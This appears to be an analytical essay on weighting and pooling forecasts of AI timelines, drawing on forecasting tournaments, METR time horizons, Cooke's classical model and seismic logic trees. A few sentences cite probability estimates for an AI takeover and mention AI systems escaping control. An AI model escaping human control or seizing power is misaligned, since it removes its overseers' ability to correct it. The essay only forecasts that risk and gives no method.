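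In spring 2026 the panel also forecast METR's time horizon, in the round that the Forecasting Research Institute published with its AGI dates. Those forecasts can be scored only if the measure keeps working, and METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Another question asked the panel when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* suggests that date is closer, but the question requires AI to do better than parity. Good Judgment, which has a stake in superforecasters' reputation, argued in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the institute's summary of the panel's answers had left out important nuance.

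A one-year survey by AI Digest gives a more flattering picture. It collected forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, mostly readers of its newsletter and followers on X. Half of them expected machines that beat human workers at every task by 2030. The results come from the Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*:

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
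| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted benchmark results well but effects in the wider world badly. Many gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Between 70% and 87% of those ranges did so for the benchmarks, but only 58% did for revenue. Weights based on the accuracy of benchmark forecasts may therefore not suit forecasts of wider effects, such as the automation of most jobs.

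A faulty benchmark can also distort forecasters' accuracy scores. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. People who forecast 88% may have scored worse partly because of these faults.

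Epoch AI also used the survey to test whether recent accuracy favours short timelines, comparing people who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. On the benchmark questions, the early group had a mean score of −0.014 and the late group 0.059, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2. A difference that large would arise by chance about 39% of the time. An analyst who weighted the respondents by these scores would therefore have no reason to move the combined timeline earlier or later.

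*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) found that measured progress in 2025 ran at roughly 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025. If that continued, events the scenario puts at the end of 2027 would happen around the middle of 2029. The scenario was faster than its authors' own median forecasts, so the shortfall is weaker evidence against their forecasting than against the scenario.

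Before turning a forecasting record into a weight, an analyst has to choose whether to score the predicted level or the predicted gain, because the same forecast can look much better on one than on the other. The AI 2027 scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. *Checking in on AI-2027* calls the actual scores, 80% in August and 82% in late September, remarkably close. But OpenAI's o3 had already reached about 72% before the scenario came out, so the scenario predicted a gain of about 13 points, and models had gained only about 8 by August and 10 by late September. The forecast looks excellent as a level, but the predicted gain was about 30% too high against the September score and about 60% too high against the August one.

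Some of the grading also depends on quantities that nobody measures well, such as uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up the work of AI researchers. In reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project conceded that its uplift estimate for early 2025 had been too high because it had not yet seen a METR study on the subject, and said it wished it had better data. A scenario also gives one path rather than probabilities, so its grade can set a weight only when there is a rival forecast to compare it with. A forecast of half the scenario's pace would have been closer to the 65% than the scenario was, but a forecast of no progress would have been much further away.

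### What would have to carry over

Tournament forecasters' scores from season to season showed that skill at short-range forecasting lasts. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* adds that psychological tests help predict this skill when few questions have resolved, and that past performance predicts it better once more have. However, this evidence comes from forecasting competitions with short-range questions, and *AIA Forecaster* notes that superforecasting ability in one domain does not necessarily transfer to another.

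Past accuracy can set weights for forecasts of AI timelines only if skill at forecasting one or two years ahead carries over to forecasting ten or more years ahead. If r is the correlation between short-range and long-range skill, a forecaster one standard deviation above the mean at short range should, on average, be r standard deviations above the mean at long range. Short-range scores would be an excellent basis for weights if r were 0.8, but nearly useless if it were 0.1. Nobody has measured r for AI forecasts. Climate scientists face a similar gap when they use a model's fit to the present climate to judge its future skill, but they can test this approach on simulated futures.

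Evidence from other technologies is scarce. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) found perhaps only two earlier publications with data on accuracy beyond 25 years. It also cites a study by Fye and colleagues in which 38 to 39% of technology forecasts succeeded at ranges of up to ten years, but only 14% at longer ranges. Despite this decline, weights based on past accuracy would still be valid if the better forecasters remained more accurate than the others.

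Past accuracy on short questions may be a poor basis for weights, because a habit of expecting little change scores well on most of them. Suppose a certain kind of breakthrough has a 2% chance of happening in any year, and one forecaster says 2% each year while another says 0.1%. There is an 82% chance that ten years pass without a breakthrough, which would give the second forecaster the better record. Properly measured, that lead is small, because the second forecaster gave the ten quiet years a probability only 1.2 times as high as the first did. A single breakthrough would count 20 to 1 in favour of the first. But an analyst who simply ranks the two by their records will most likely place the worse forecaster first for the whole decade. This may partly explain the success of the no-change algorithm in the tournament.

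The scored questions must also be ones on which the rival views disagree. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, which announced the tournament's first results, quotes the finding that the participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. When two camps make the same short-range predictions, the outcomes can't justify giving one camp more weight than the other. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades. They differ mainly over how much can be inferred from benchmark scores about how close human-level AI is.

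*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had already identified slow feedback and the lack of good proxies as the main difficulties. One response is to look harder for proxies, as *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) did by asking experts for nearer-term questions whose answers would change their estimates of AI risk. Suppose someone puts that risk at 10% and gives a certain event a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If the event would raise their estimate to 30% and its absence would lower it to 5%, the question of whether it happens is informative. The figures are also consistent, because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. If neither answer would change the estimate, a good score on the question is no reason to trust the person's view of the risk.

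Inputs to timeline models are promising proxies because they affect the dates directly. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts with those in a model by Epoch AI:

| Input | Epoch AI | Tournament experts | Tournament superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly improvement in algorithms | 62–347% | 41–70% | 23–58% |
| Yearly growth in spending on a training run | 34–91% | 6–20% | 6–11% |

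(The figures for algorithms are converted from powers of ten.) In the newer Epoch AI data that Astral Codex Ten used in its retrospective on Cotra's model, algorithmic progress is about 200% a year, well above both tournament ranges. The experts were again slightly closer than the superforecasters, but neither group's timelines should get much credit for this input. Epoch AI produced both the winning range and the data, so an independent measurement would be a better test.

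Another option is to score people on how well they predict one another's answers instead of outcomes, which the institute calls intersubjective accuracy. In the tournament, the people who were best at this gave lower estimates of every catastrophic risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives this as one of three reasons for trusting superforecasters over experts on biological catastrophes. The other two are signs that the most worried experts were too pessimistic in general and some "scant" evidence from track records. The near-tie in the 2025 scores weakens the argument from track records. The argument from intersubjective accuracy has a deeper problem, because someone who knows exactly what a mistaken crowd believes will score very well.

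Many sources have no accuracy scores. Grace and colleagues say they know of no unusual forecasting skill among the AI researchers they surveyed, although the average of many noisy answers can still be fairly accurate. A rule based on track records can only give such a survey a default weight, which somebody has to choose.

### Good forecasters on opposite sides

Forecasters with good short-range records can still disagree widely about AI. Superforecasters qualified on questions that mostly resolved within two years, and the members of Samotsvety also have excellent records on short-range questions. A comment on the summary of the tournament's AI forecasts compares Samotsvety's 25% estimate for an AI takeover by 2100 with the tournament superforecasters' 2.13% for a catastrophe caused by AI. The two events are not identical, so the true disagreement could be smaller or larger, but wording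 is unlikely to explain a twelvefold difference.

Short questions about elections, prices and wars test how well people use base rates and recent news. They hardly test beliefs about whether AI systems will become very powerful or escape control, so people can score well whatever they believe about that. Their views on AI come from other sources, such as how long they have studied the subject and whom they discuss it with.

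The tournament's experts were also a selected group. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and worry about AI is common in that movement. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One commenter suggested that the experts who agreed to spend months on such an odd project, and stayed, were especially open to unusual ideas, including ideas about AI risk, but nobody has tested this. Another commenter noted that several forecasters who did well in a public contest two years in a row, including Samotsvety and Metaculus, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster, but acknowledged that the sample was tiny.

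Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that the groups' forecasts did not converge during the tournament's months of debate either, despite rewards for sharing good arguments. An analyst who wants to "weight the superforecasters" therefore still has to say which ones. If both candidates have good short-range records, the analyst is setting the weight by judgement.

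### Questions due by 2030

The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. The institute can then compare each participant's accuracy on two-year forecasts with their accuracy on eight-year forecasts, and check whether the people who did well on the eight-year forecasts hold different views about the long run. The comparison would give the first direct estimate of r over a range that matters for AI timelines. The institute plans a further comparison in 2050.

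Several of the 2030 questions are about AI's effects, which forecasters have so far predicted less accurately than benchmark results. They cover US spending on computer research, the share of adults in rich countries in the labour force, and the share of US output from software and information services. Others are about when the first advanced AI will become publicly known and whether Bostrom will affirm that general AI exists.

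The Bostrom question could change the weights a lot, but only if he says yes by 2030. A yes would favor the experts, who gave it a 9% chance, over the superforecasters, who gave it 1%, by 9 to 1. Otherwise, the superforecasters would gain by 99 to 91, which is less than 1.1 to 1. Most questions about unlikely events are similarly lopsided, so a decade in which none of those events happened would leave the weights almost unchanged.

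The panel's questions for 2030 will help set weights less than their number suggests. One of them asks members to predict which scenario of AI progress the panel itself will consider closest to reality in 2030. The average expert expected 23% of members to choose the "rapid" scenario. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its report after readers objected that it had presented this figure as the probability of rapid progress. Members who predict the panel's opinion well may not understand AI better. On the total capacity of the world's largest data centres in 2030, the median expert predicts 92 gigawatts and the median superforecaster 86. The institute can't distinguish those forecasts statistically, so the true figure will be a poor guide to which group deserves more weight.

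## Whether AI forecasts are independent of each other

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts and superforecasters gave almost the same forecast of data centre capacity. Their agreement is good evidence for the forecast if the two groups reached it separately, but much weaker evidence if they relied on the same reports. The same problem affects forecasts of AI timelines, since many forecasters moved to earlier dates in the same few years.

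### The effective number of sources

Suppose n sources forecast the same quantity without bias. Their errors all have the same variance, σ², and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ. The error variance of their plain average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

For m sources with unrelated errors, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent sources:

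m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five sources with a pairwise correlation of 0.6 count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent sources. Adding more sources with the same correlation barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, which is about 1.7 in this case.

| Correlation of errors | 5 sources | 10 sources | 50 sources | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 50 | None |
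| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Correlated sources look more reliable than they are, because a shared error doesn't make them disagree. Suppose five sources each forecast a date with a typical error of 10 years, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6. The standard deviation between their dates will be only about 6.3 years. An analyst who treated the sources as independent would divide that by √5 and expect the average to be wrong by about 2.8 years, but its typical error is 8.2 years.

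If the sources are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation, equal weights are still best, and the correlation affects only how confident we should be in the average. The weights should change when some pairs are more correlated than others, for example when four sources use the same model and the fifth doesn't.

In the formula, ρ is the correlation between forecasters' errors, not between their forecasts. Two excellent forecasters will usually agree, even if their small errors are unrelated. Measuring ρ therefore requires known outcomes, which we don't yet have for AI timelines.

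### Teams of AI forecasters

Short-range questions have known outcomes. In early 2026, Metaculus ran a tournament in which 173 AI forecasting systems, or bots, answered 297 questions. It combined the bots into teams of different sizes, starting with the best, and compared the teams with ten professional forecasters on 99 of the questions.

The top bot alone scored −4.51 (a negative score means the professionals did better). Teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. Scores fell as teams grew larger, then levelled off at about 50 bots.

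If the bots had been equally good and their errors unrelated, a team of ten should have done clearly better than a team of two. At a correlation of 0.6, going from two bots to ten would raise the effective number of independent bots only from 1.25 to 1.6, so strong dependence could explain the nearly flat result. But differences in skill could also explain it, since each added bot was weaker than the ones before, and Metaculus explains the decline beyond ten bots this way. The scores for small teams were also too noisy to rank, so this test can't separate the two explanations.

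The bots had inputs in common. Metaculus gave the 65 bots in its own comparison the same prompt, and the twelve best all got their news from the AskNews service. The tournament's winner and its best open-source bot also used AskNews, so a story missing from that service could have led to errors in all their forecasts. The developer of the open-source bot included the language model Grok because it had a low correlation with the other models. The bot came 11th, but its rank doesn't show how much Grok contributed.

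### Forecasts that contain other forecasts

For timelines, an analyst has to look at how people made each forecast. Epoch AI notes that Cotra's personal forecast still comes from her biological anchors model, with updated inputs. According to an Astral Codex Ten excerpt on the wiki page *Ajeya Cotra*, she moved her forecast to 2040 partly because she had read Davidson's compute-centric framework and found it convincing. That framework, a later model than his semi-informative priors, extends the approach that Cotra's own model had made influential.

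Other entries in Epoch AI's review also overlap. Karnofsky drew on several of the listed models. Samotsvety's timelines shortened largely because its members had shifted from outside-view to inside-view models. Those members had qualified for the team partly through their record on Metaculus. The survey of AI researchers is more plausibly independent, although its respondents see the same AI products and news as everyone else.

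Metaculus also displays its combined forecast, so its users can see what others think before they answer. In the bot tournament, it hid the professionals' forecasts to prevent copying. Suppose every forecaster on a question moves halfway towards the displayed average. The average stays the same and the spread halves, but nobody has learned anything new about AI. (Seeing other forecasts can still help someone who has misread the question.)

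### METR's time horizon as a common input

Several forecasts from 2026 rely on the same measurement, METR's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that an AI system completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and tested AI systems on the same ones. For each system, they fitted a curve of success rate against task length and found where it crossed 50%. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

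The AI Futures Project originally used METR's time horizon measure to forecast when an automated coder would arrive. Naam says in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that other well-known charts of a coming AI takeoff often use the same data. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its figures directly from METR, so it isn't a second measurement.

There is little data on long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used 228 tasks, of which only 31 take people eight hours or longer. *How to game the METR plot* counted just 14 tasks in the earlier set that take one to four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025. METR's 16-hour limit on reliable measurements applies to the tasks it was using in mid-2026. Its November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to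 Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

An error in the measure affects every forecast that uses it, but the errors METR has described would move forecast dates by months, which is small compared with the decades between published timelines. In March 2026, METR described a fix to its statistical model that lowered its estimates of recent systems' horizons by up to 20%. If the horizon doubles every seven months, a 20% reduction delays the date at which it reaches any given length by about two months. An error of a factor of two, which METR called typical in January 2026, would move the date by seven months.

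In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the human times come from a very small and biased sample. If those people all took twice as long as typical professionals, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would not change.

A larger risk is the shared assumption that these horizons show how well AI can do other work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, a gap of five to seven doublings, or three to four years at the same growth rate. Naam argues from OpenAI and Google data that AI can handle only much shorter tasks in those companies' real work. At OpenAI, he says, the horizon for real work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend implied. If he is right, the forecasts that extrapolate this trend are all too early, and comparing them with each other would not have revealed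 the error.

A reply to *How to game the METR plot* points out that the case for exponential growth also relies on six years of earlier results and similar trends in other datasets. This supports the growth trend well, but it doesn't establish how time horizons on test tasks translate into real work.

### Three methods from one group

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project reduced its reliance on METR's measure by adding two other ways to forecast when the automated coder will arrive. One extrapolates coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, and the other extrapolates the leading AI developer's revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because they had agreed "independently".

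The new methods add evidence, since a mistake in METR's task times wouldn't change a company's revenue. But the methods share one underlying model of how AI capabilities grow, and the same people chose the parameters for all three, including how much revenue or uplift an automated coder would imply. They tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, though Lifland did look at the results of a simplified uplift model before setting his. They acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

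Forecasters within the group also rely on one another, and in one case the effect is easy to calculate. The simplified model assumes that uplift (how many times as fast AI makes programmers) minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2 and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20, so uplift minus 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings. Surveys of Anthropic's staff, after a correction for one unusually strong model, suggest a doubling time of 3.5 months, which would put an automated coder about 15 months away. Kokotajlo used 5 months, partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, which puts it about 21 months away.

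Deferring to colleagues with relevant knowledge is sensible. But anyone who averages Kokotajlo's forecast with Lifland's will count some of Lifland's opinion twice.

### Whether earlier dates confirm one another

Sarma and colleagues view agreement more favourably, arguing that the signal is stronger because expert surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models, which they call "independent methods", have all shifted towards earlier dates. The survey median moved from 2060 in the 2022 round to 2047 in the 2023 round. The Metaculus median moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, and the central estimate of compute-based models moved to around 2030 with updated data.

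Forecasting methods differ enough for a shared shift towards earlier dates to be informative. A survey can be wrong because researchers misjudge their field, while a compute-based model can be wrong about spending or hardware. The claim is only about the direction of the shift, not specific dates. Forecasters also don't simply follow one another. In late 2025, for example, Kokotajlo moved his date from about 2027 to about 2030, while the longer-term trend was towards earlier dates.

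However, the forecasters may all have reacted to the same evidence. ChatGPT came out between the two survey rounds, and everyone in the field saw what it could do. If three groups respond to one event, that is some evidence that the event matters, but a reader who has already taken the event into account shouldn't count the responses as three more independent pieces of evidence.

Correcting a shared mistake can also look like new agreement. According to Astral Codex Ten's retrospective on Cotra's model, its 2050s date is no longer plausible, and most of the error came from her low estimate of algorithmic progress. Once better data replaced that estimate, forecasts that drew on her model would all have shifted to earlier dates, even without any other new evidence.

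Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that the field has few independent modellers, and that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives that can lead to correlated errors. The methods are also not fully independent, because their users read one another's work. The shift therefore deserves more weight than a change in one method would, but less than three separate confirmations would.

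### Three remedies for double counting

The simplest remedy is to average within each family of related sources first, so that each family gets one vote. The result depends on where the family ends, as Epoch AI's ten timelines show:

| Grouping | Votes | Probability of transformative AI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Every timeline separate | 10 | 37% |
| Cotra's two entries together | 9 | 35% |
| Karnofsky added to that family | 8 | 33% |
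| Samotsvety and Metaculus added too | 6 | 24% |

The first merger is easy to defend because Cotra's two entries use the same model. The last merger cuts the combined weight of five forecasts from three eighths to a sixth, on the grounds that the forecasters had probably read similar work. Grouping forecasts into families also treats any two forecasts as sharing either all their evidence or none, when most forecasters share some of it.

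Another remedy is to reduce the weight of sources with similar outputs, as the climate similarity formula does. This doesn't require deciding which sources belong to the same family, but it can reduce the weight of sources that agree because they are all accurate. Suppose the true date is 2040. Three unrelated forecasters say 2039, 2040 and 2041, and a fourth says 2075. The plain average is about 2049. If the first three are treated as copies and given the combined weight of one forecaster, the average moves to about 2058, because the least accurate forecast now has half the total weight.

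Similar forecasts also don't reliably show a common origin. Cotra's personal forecast and Samotsvety's both give 60% by 2050, while her model gives 47%. A rule that compared only these figures would link her forecast more closely to Samotsvety's than to the model she derived it from. Most AI timelines offer only a few points on a curve to compare, whereas climate scientists can compare detailed maps.

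The third remedy is to list the documented datasets, models and earlier forecasts behind each source, then estimate how much of its error could come from inputs it shares with others. For example, two forecasts might both extrapolate METR's trend over ten more doublings, each with a typical error of 24 months. If the doubling time is uncertain by 1.5 months, the ten doublings give both forecasts a shared typical error of 15 months. If the rest of their errors are unrelated, the correlation between their total errors is 15²/24², or about 0.39, and the two forecasts count as about 1.4 independent ones.

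If a third forecast is as accurate as the two related forecasts but uses none of the same inputs, the best weights are about 41% for the third and just under 30% for each of the related two. Weighting the related pair as a single forecast would give 50% to the third and 25% to each of the pair, which is right only if the related forecasts have identical errors. For a published model, the analyst can check the calculation by changing the shared input and seeing how far the forecast date moves.

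This is the best of the three remedies because it allows for partial dependence and doesn't penalise agreement itself. Others can also check the list of inputs, but it will leave out private conversations and half-remembered blog posts. A forecaster who documents everything will also look more dependent than one who publishes only a date. An analyst can reduce that unfairness by assuming undocumented forecasts are at least as correlated with the rest as the documented ones.

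## Whether publishing the weights is enough

An analyst who lists the inputs behind each forecast can also publish the weights, the pooling rule and the reasons for both. Critics can then change a number and recalculate, which is the main advantage of judged weights over unstated ones. But the weights are still a matter of opinion, even when published. Specialists in nuclear safety and earthquakes have had to decide what else to require of expert judgement, because they advise on events that are too rare or too dangerous to observe.

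### Cooke's four principles

Cooke proposed four conditions that any scientific use of expert judgement should meet. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, list them:

- Scrutability: reviewers can inspect all the data, including the experts' names and answers, and can reproduce the results.
- Empirical control: analysts check the experts' numbers against measurements.
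- Neutrality: the method encourages experts to state their true opinions and doesn't bias the results.
- Fairness: nobody judges the experts before processing their answers.

Publishing the weights mostly achieves scrutability. Epoch AI shows how each of its eight respondents weighted the timelines, but identifies them only by number. Studies that use Cooke's classical model also fall slightly short of full scrutability, because they publish the experts' names and answers but not which expert gave which answer.

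Empirical control is harder because it requires questions whose answers someone can check. Cooke and Goossens argue that a problem suits expert judgement only if relevant measurements exist, even though nobody can measure the quantity itself. For example, scientists don't measure a substance's toxicity in people, but they have measured it in other species. General-knowledge questions are no substitute, because experts' performance on them does not predict their performance in their own field.

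Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, prefer test questions that ask for predictions in the same subject as the questions of interest, and treat questions about existing data from a neighbouring subject as a last resort. They also want both sets of questions to have the same format. In two studies they cite, experts who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on one another.

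Neutrality can lower a combination's score. In a study of Dutch office rents, the classical model gave all the weight to one portfolio manager, A. Combining A with another manager, C, would have scored higher. But a third manager, B, had better statistical accuracy than C, and the rule that rewards honest answers doesn't let an analyst include C while leaving out B.

Fairness rules out weights based on reputation. Epoch AI's staff gave high weights to Samotsvety and Metaculus partly because they knew and trusted them. That trust may be deserved, but the staff set the weights without scoring anyone. Equal weights meet the fairness condition but involve no empirical control.

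### Agreeing on a method before seeing the answer

Cooke combines these principles with a procedure he calls rational consensus. A group agrees on a method before anyone knows its result. Members don't have to adopt the result as their own belief, but anyone who rejects it must name a scientific condition that the method violated.

According to Hanea and Nane, some specialists reject the classical model, but none that they know of has named a further condition that it violates. This defence is limited because a critic can accept all four principles and still doubt that a particular set of test questions is relevant.

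Cooke and Goossens contrast rational consensus with two less demanding goals, census and political consensus. A census describes the range of opinion in a field. To achieve this, the original guidelines for earthquake studies allowed an outlier on a panel of five to receive a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5. Such a weight reflects how common a view is among experts, not how accurate it is. A political consensus gives each interest group an equal share. The organisers of joint European and American studies of nuclear accidents chose their panels on this basis and weighted the experts equally.

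If an analyst can't find suitable test questions, Cooke and Goossens recommend settling for one of these other goals. By that standard, Epoch AI's average weights are a census of eight staff members. They are useful for showing what one well-informed group thought, but they give an outsider no reason to prefer them to another group's weights.

Official guidance on using experts also grew out of nuclear safety. In *Building on Foundations*, Cooke (2021) traces the European Union's procedures guide of 2000 to nuclear studies in the 1990s. In the United States, the most detailed guidance concerns earthquakes.

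### Logic trees for earthquakes

Engineers designing a nuclear plant need the yearly probability of strong earthquake shaking at the site. In the 1980s, two large American studies used expert judgement to estimate this and reached significantly different results. Government agencies and the power industry responded by sponsoring the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which published guidelines in 1997. The current version, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2018 *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*, describes how experts should choose and document weights.

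The experts arrange their uncertainties in a logic tree. Each node is a question, each branch is a possible answer, and the weights at each node sum to one. Suppose a tree has three nodes: which fault map to use (weights of 0.6 and 0.4), how large the largest earthquake could be (0.3 and 0.7), and how quickly shaking weakens with distance (0.5 and 0.5). The tree has eight routes, and the route that takes the first branch at every node has a weight of 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.09. An analyst calculates the probability of strong shaking for every route and takes the weighted average, which is a linear pool.

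Real trees are much larger. In the most elaborate type of study, each expert builds a separate tree, and the organisers usually combine the trees with equal weights. One such study of Swiss nuclear plants ended with 10²⁶ combinations of branches.

The more common type of large study has a single team and follows these steps:

1. The team collects data and models, and hears researchers defend rival models at workshops.
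2. It builds a preliminary tree with weights.
3. An analyst calculates how much each branch affects the result.
4. The team discusses those calculations with a review panel, revises the tree and then locks it.
5. The team writes down its reasons for every weight and every model it left out.
6. The review panel, which has followed the project throughout, confirms in a letter that the team considered the evidence properly.

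The NRC acknowledges that "there is no quantitative test" of whether a team has properly represented the reasonable range of views, and adds that such a test would make the study unnecessary. Confidence in the result therefore comes from the process and the panel's approval. A regulator who must accept or reject a study can reasonably rely on these, but they can't show that weights of 0.6 and 0.4 are better than equal weights.

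The process does deal with some problems that publishing the weights alone would not. For instance, the NRC tells teams to remove models they find indefensible instead of including them with a low weight to please everyone. Suppose all the credible branches put the yearly chance of damaging shaking at 1 in 100,000, and one that nobody believes puts it at 1 in 1,000. Giving that branch a weight of 0.01 would roughly double the combined probability.

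Readers may also learn little about the answer from the weights. When a team weights many published equations for ground shaking, the resulting range may be narrow because many of the equations agree. Some teams therefore start from one "backbone" equation and weight scaled versions of it, so that readers can see how much weight is on strong shaking and how much is on weak shaking. Someone forecasting AI could similarly weight different rates of algorithmic progress within one model.

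### Whether branch weights are probabilities

Seismologists disagree about what the weights on the branches mean. The NRC describes a weight as the team's relative degree of confidence in a model, and notes that the calculation then uses it as a probability. The manual for OpenQuake, a program for calculating earthquake hazard, uses the phrase "weights/probabilities" as though the two were the same thing.

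Critics object that the basic rules of probability don't apply to weights on earthquake models. The probabilities of several options sum to one if exactly one option is true, but no earthquake model is exactly true. Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, replies that some models are still better than others, so a weight can be the probability that a model is the best of those considered. These probabilities can sum to one because only one model can be the best.

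This answer justifies taking the weighted average but changes what it means. Suppose model A puts the yearly chance of damaging shaking at 1%, model B puts it at 3%, and A has a 60% chance of being the better model. The weighted average, 1.8%, is the expected forecast of the better model. It is also a good estimate of the chance of shaking if the better model is close to the truth, but not if both models leave out the same geological fault.

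The question was still open a decade later. In *Logic tree branches' weights in the probabilistic seismic hazard analysis*, Motaghed, Eftekhari and colleagues (2023) argue for combining two interpretations of probability, one based on agreement within a group and the other on a physical tendency to produce an outcome.

The same ambiguity affects AI timelines. Epoch AI asked its staff how likely each model's assumptions were to be essentially accurate, then rescaled the answers to sum to one. Suppose someone gives the five models chances of 30%, 10%, 10%, 5% and 5%, leaving a 40% chance that none is right. After rescaling, the weights are 50%, 17%, 17%, 8% and 8%. A colleague who thinks each model is only a third as likely to be right, leaving an 80% chance that none is, gets the same weights. Publishing the original answers alongside the rescaled ones would let readers see the difference.

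### Four properties of a weighting scheme

Whether a set of weights counts as a method depends on four properties, and disclosure provides only the first:

- Weights are transparent if readers can see them and the reasons for them. Epoch AI's appendix is an example.
- They are reproducible if another analyst who follows the same instructions gets the same weights, as with the climate formula ClimWIP.
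- They are fixed in advance if the analyst set the rule before seeing the combined result. A group that reaches rational consensus does this.
- They are tested if they have beaten equal weights on outcomes not used to set them. Performance weights from the classical model have done so on held-out calibration questions.

Published weights let an outsider repeat a calculation, but they don't show how to arrive at the same weights. The NRC requires enough documentation for an outsider to repeat the hazard analysis using the original team's weights. A second team with the same data might choose different ones. Anyone can also repeat Epoch AI's calculation, but nobody could work out from its instructions that biological anchors should get a weight of 0.50.

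Fixing the rule in advance can also conflict with getting the details right. The NRC recommends showing experts only the relative importance of each issue at the first workshop, and hiding the actual hazard to discourage bias. By the third workshop, it recommends showing them the actual results, because they may need these to finish their models. They can still change the weights at that point, so an expert who learns that the preliminary tree implies a very expensive plant may look harder for faults in the branches that led to that result.

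The table applies the four properties to the main schemes for weighting forecasts. Each property is a matter of degree, so the entries give a reason as well as a verdict.

| Scheme | Transparent | Reproducible | Fixed in advance | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's review | Yes: it publishes all eight sets of weights and comments on the reasons | No: eight colleagues gave biological anchors anything from 0.14 to 0.83 | No evidence of it: the review mentions no rule set before the staff saw the forecasts | No: the event it forecasts has not happened |
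| Classical model | Mostly: studies publish the answers and scores, but don't match names to answers | Yes: the formula gives one set of weights once the questions and settings are chosen | Usually: panels tend to agree on the rule first | Partly: it won in 42 of 49 studies, but on calibration questions |
| Climate weighting (ClimWIP) | Yes: the code is public | Yes: the same models, features and settings give the same weights | Mostly: Brunner and colleagues tuned it on model output before using real observations | Partly: it helped in about 85% of cases, with other climate models as the truth |
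| Equal-weight average | Yes: the list of sources shows every weight | Yes: each of n listed sources gets 1/n | Only if the analyst fixed the list first | It is the benchmark: it often matches or beats estimated weights |

None of the four has passed a test on the question that matters most to its users, whether that is warming by 2100 or the arrival of advanced AI. The classical model and ClimWIP have at least been tested on related questions. Equal weights have a long record in economics, but mostly for forecasts of a few months or years.

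### How a fully disclosed scheme can mislead

An analyst can publish every step of an aggregation and still have chosen the steps after seeing the result. For example, an analyst could start with Epoch AI's average weights and its published probabilities of transformative AI by 2050, keep only the two inside-view models, and rescale their weights to get 46%. The stated reason could be that broad historical rates ignore the details of AI. Another analyst could argue that detailed models depend on too many guesses, keep only the three outside-view models, and get 10%. Even if both published their model lists, weights and reasons, readers could not tell whether they settled on those reasons before seeing the results.

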